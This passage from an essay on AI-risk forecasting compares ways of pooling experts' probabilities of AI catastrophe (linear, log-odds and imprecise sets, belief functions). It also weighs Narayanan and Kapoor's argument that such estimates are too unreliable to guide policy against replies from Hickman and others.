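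The spread can also make a measure look hopeless when it isn't. Suppose a quarter of experts think aligning advanced AI will be easy and the rest think it almost impossible. If the difficulty is a fixed fact, more alignment research may achieve little in either case. But the experts might instead disagree about who will build the technology, either a few well-funded developers who can afford an alignment team or many developers who can't. A policy could then change which of these happens. The probabilities would look the same either way, so the planner has to ask what the experts disagree about.

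### A separate risk for each threat model

A planner can also report the risk from each threat model instead of a total, which is useful because a measure that helps against one threat may do nothing against another. In the next example, two experts agree that the risk of catastrophe is 5%, counting only the route that causes it first. Testing AI agents for attempts to escape human control would halve the risk of takeover. Screening orders for synthetic DNA would cut the risk from misuse by 80%. Neither measure affects the other risk.

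| | Takeover | Misuse | Total | Reduction from testing | Reduction from screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 4% | 1% | 5% | 2 points | 0.8 points |
| Expert 2 | 0.1% | 4.9% | 5% | 0.05 points | 3.92 points |
| Linear pool | 2.05% | 2.95% | 5% | 1.03 points | 2.36 points |

If the planner asks only whether there will be a catastrophe, linear and geometric pooling both give 5%, which doesn't help the planner choose between the measures. The separate risks favour screening if the two measures cost the same. They also show that the experts disagree about which measure to choose, which can't be seen from their shared total.

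Some measures reduce one risk and increase another. Suppose that restricting advanced AI to a few licensed companies would halve the risk from misuse but raise the risk of takeover by a quarter, because fewer outsiders could inspect the systems. The total risk would rise by half a point under Expert 1's figures and fall by about 2.4 points under Expert 2's.

Reporting each threat model separately may also narrow the dispute. The Forecasting Research Institute has found that superforecasters and specialists agree fairly closely about AI's biological and cyber risks. An office might be able to act on those risks while the argument about AI takeover continues.

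Even separate estimates of the risk from each route don't show how much a policy would change that risk. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's work illustrates this with an asteroid. If everyone expects governments to deflect any asteroid heading for Earth, the probability of an impact is close to zero, but that doesn't mean nobody needs to deflect asteroids. For asteroids, we can estimate the risk without any human response. The commenter sees no such baseline for AI, because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making a good product, and concludes that probabilities of AI catastrophe are useless. But they can be useful without that baseline, because a planner only needs to know the risk under each policy the government might actually adopt. Surveys rarely ask for those probabilities.

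### Pooling into a set

In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling with Imprecise Probabilities*, Stewart and Ojea Quintana reject the assumption that a group's opinion has to be a single probability. Their main rule returns a set that contains each expert's probabilities and every weighted average of them. If two experts report 10% and 0.1%, the set contains every probability from 0.1% to 10%.

The idea comes from the philosopher Isaac Levi, who distinguished the agreement people reach at the end of an inquiry from the agreement they need at the start. To begin one together, they can suspend judgement on whatever they dispute and keep what they agree on. The two experts agree that the risk is between 0.1% and 10%, so the set excludes only values outside that range.

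The set avoids much of the conflict between requirements that limits single-number rules. It satisfies event-by-event pooling, marginalization, unanimity, zero preservation and external Bayesianity all at once, whereas a fixed formula that returns one probability can do so only by copying one expert. Suppose the earlier experts start at 50% and 10% and then see evidence that multiplies the odds by four. The set runs from 10% to 50% before the evidence. Updating every probability in it gives a range from 30.8% to 80%, which is exactly what the planner gets by pooling the updated reports. The original equal-weight average of 30% becomes 63.2%, which is not the equal-weight average of the updated reports but is still in the set, because the set includes every possible weighting.

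Independence survives in a weaker form. In the earlier example, where one expert gives each of two premises 90% and the other gives each 10%, some of the averages in the set make the premises correlated. But learning that one premise is true still leaves the range for the other at 10% to 90%. A smaller set containing only the experts' own probabilities preserves independence completely.

The averages have their own justification. Elkin and Pettigrew report that for any probabilities outside the larger set, there are alternatives that every expert expects to be more accurate. This is not true of any probabilities inside the set.

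In *Radical Pooling and Imprecise Probabilities*, Ojea Quintana extends the approach to people who disagree about which possibilities exist, as scientists may during a scientific revolution. They find common ground by suspending judgement on the possibilities themselves. This suits rival threat models, since one expert may never have thought of an outcome that another considers likely.

### What a set can't decide

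A wide set of probabilities may fail to rank the options. Suppose a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of damage, and a measure costing 3 units would cut its probability by a tenth. If the risk is 10%, the measure saves 10 units on average and is worth buying. If the risk is 0.1%, it saves only 0.1 and isn't. A planner whose set includes both figures knows that the measure is worth buying if the risk is above 3%, but can't tell whether to buy it.

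Several decision rules exist for sets of probabilities. One, by Gilboa and Schmeidler, chooses the option with the best worst case. Here both options do worst if the risk is 10%, and buying the measure is better at that risk, so the planner buys it. This amounts to adopting the more alarmed expert's estimate and ignoring the other. Levi's rule permits any option that is best under at least one probability in the set. That allows both buying and not buying, so the planner needs another way to choose between them.

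Elkin and Pettigrew defend caution with the example of Lisa and Stan, a couple buying a used car together. Lisa thinks it is worth $6,000 and Stan would pay $9,999. If they compromise on $8,000, Lisa expects to lose money, so they should buy only at a price they both accept. This advice is sensible for a couple who can walk away from the deal, but a government that walks away from a decision about AI still faces whatever risk there is.

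The set also gets wider as more people join the panel, and it doesn't reflect how many people hold each view. Elkin and Pettigrew acknowledge that a single extreme expert can stretch it to something like 1% to 99%. The rule has no way to give that expert less weight. The 163 forecasts of AI extinction from the 2022 tournament would produce a set from zero to about 92%.

Stewart and Ojea Quintana reply that common ground naturally shrinks as more people have to share it, and that evidence rather than pooling should narrow the range of probabilities. A planner who considers some experts better informed should treat their opinions as evidence, as in supra-Bayesian pooling. This fairly describes what the set of probabilities is for, but evidence about AI catastrophe may arrive too slowly to narrow the range before a government has to act. Evidence can even widen the range in the short run, an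 effect called dilation.

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes another kind of range. Each expert divides 100% between evidence for catastrophe, evidence against it, and ignorance. "Belief" is the share for catastrophe, and "plausibility" is everything except the share against. Lohn shows that a sceptic who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% and a worried expert who puts it at 25% could both have a belief of 0.05%. The sceptic might assign 49.95% to evidence against catastrophe and 50% to ignorance, while the worried expert assigns 0.15% and 99.8%. They would then agree on the case for catastrophe but disagree about the case against it and about how much they don't know.

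Asking experts for these shares could reveal a disagreement that a single probability hides, but combining the shares is harder. Lohn takes two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If both assign the rest to ignorance, their combined belief is 32% and the plausibility is 100%. If both assign the rest to certainty that there will be no catastrophe, one standard rule gives 4.2% for both belief and plausibility, while another gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%. Lohn accepts that such varied results are an important shortcoming, and that the experts would still be trying to "quantify the unknowable".

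### Should these probabilities inform policy at all?

Narayanan and Kapoor say in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments shouldn't rely on these estimates, whether pooled or not. They don't object to forecasting as research, or to companies using it. But they argue that a government that restricts people's freedom has to justify the restriction to those people, and can't do so with a controversial belief that reasonable people may reject. If the justification is a probability, someone must be able to explain where it came from.

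They consider three possible sources. The first is a record of similar events, such as the accident records insurers use to price car insurance. People have compared AI catastrophe to the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but we can't learn much from these about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. titotal adds in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend fitted to deaths from AI so far would probably imply a tiny risk of extinction, but only for current technology.

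Theory can sometimes substitute for a record of past catastrophes. Nobody has seen an asteroid cause human extinction, but astronomers can estimate the risk from thousands of small impacts and the relationship between asteroid size and impact frequency. There is no comparable theory of technological progress and government.

That leaves personal judgement, which others might trust if the forecaster has a good track record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that you can't tell from a track record whether someone exaggerates very small risks. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who also knows it but never gives a forecast below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million questions to show with 95% confidence that the first is better under the logarithmic score, and a trillion under the Brier score.

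Those figures assume that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out. By a rough calculation, detecting exaggeration would then take about 100,000 questions under either score, or about 1,000 if every event had a true probability below 1%. That is easier than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, but their conclusion still holds for AI because nobody has 1,000 resolved questions that resemble AI catastrophe.

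Pooling doesn't help if the forecasters share a bias, and Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that they do. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about using such estimates in cost-benefit analysis. With billions of lives at stake, even a 1% risk can seem to justify stopping AI development, so a drastic policy would depend on a figure that nobody can defend. They want governments to choose policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

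A poker player can usefully calculate the odds of an opponent's hand because they know the rules. If we understand AI as poorly as someone who has never seen a pack of cards understands poker, experts would do more good by working out how a catastrophe could happen than by refining its probability.

Hickman, who worked on forecasting platforms and research, replies in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024) that nobody can avoid judging the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which raises the question of how much. They recommend policies that suit a range of estimates but don't specify the range. Calling a risk "negligible" is also an estimate, but a vaguer one. A reader of their essay argued that if nobody can estimate the risk, then nobody can be confident that restrictions would make it worse. The reader added that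 a good policy should also help if the risk turns out to be high.

Stating numbers also exposes mistakes that a phrase like "very unlikely" would hide, including one in an example of Hickman's. A sceptic puts the risk of AI catastrophe at one in a million, but would raise it to one in 1,000 after a huge AI-assisted cyberattack, which the sceptic thinks has a 1% chance of happening. These figures contradict each other, because a 1% chance of reaching one in 1,000 implies a risk of at least one in 100,000 today.

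Narayanan and Kapoor can still answer that a government's refusal to act doesn't reveal a probability. An official who rejects the measure costing 3 may think the risk is below 3%, but may also doubt that the measure would work, or object to limiting people's freedom on such weak evidence. And those who want restrictions are asking others to bear the burden, so it is reasonable to expect more justification from them. This is a strong argument against presenting a pooled survey figure as sufficient grounds for a ban, but a weaker one against spending public money on precautions, since governments have to divide their budgets among uncertain dangers anyway.

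Only some policy decisions require a pooled probability. In the example with 1,000 units of damage, a measure that cuts the risk by a tenth is worth buying if it costs less than 0.1, even on the sceptic's estimate, and isn't worth buying if it costs more than 10, even on the worried expert's. Between those prices, the decision depends on how the planner combines the two estimates. A planner who averages the probabilities would pay up to 5.05, and one who averages the log-odds would pay up to 1.04, so only the first would buy the measure at a price of 3.
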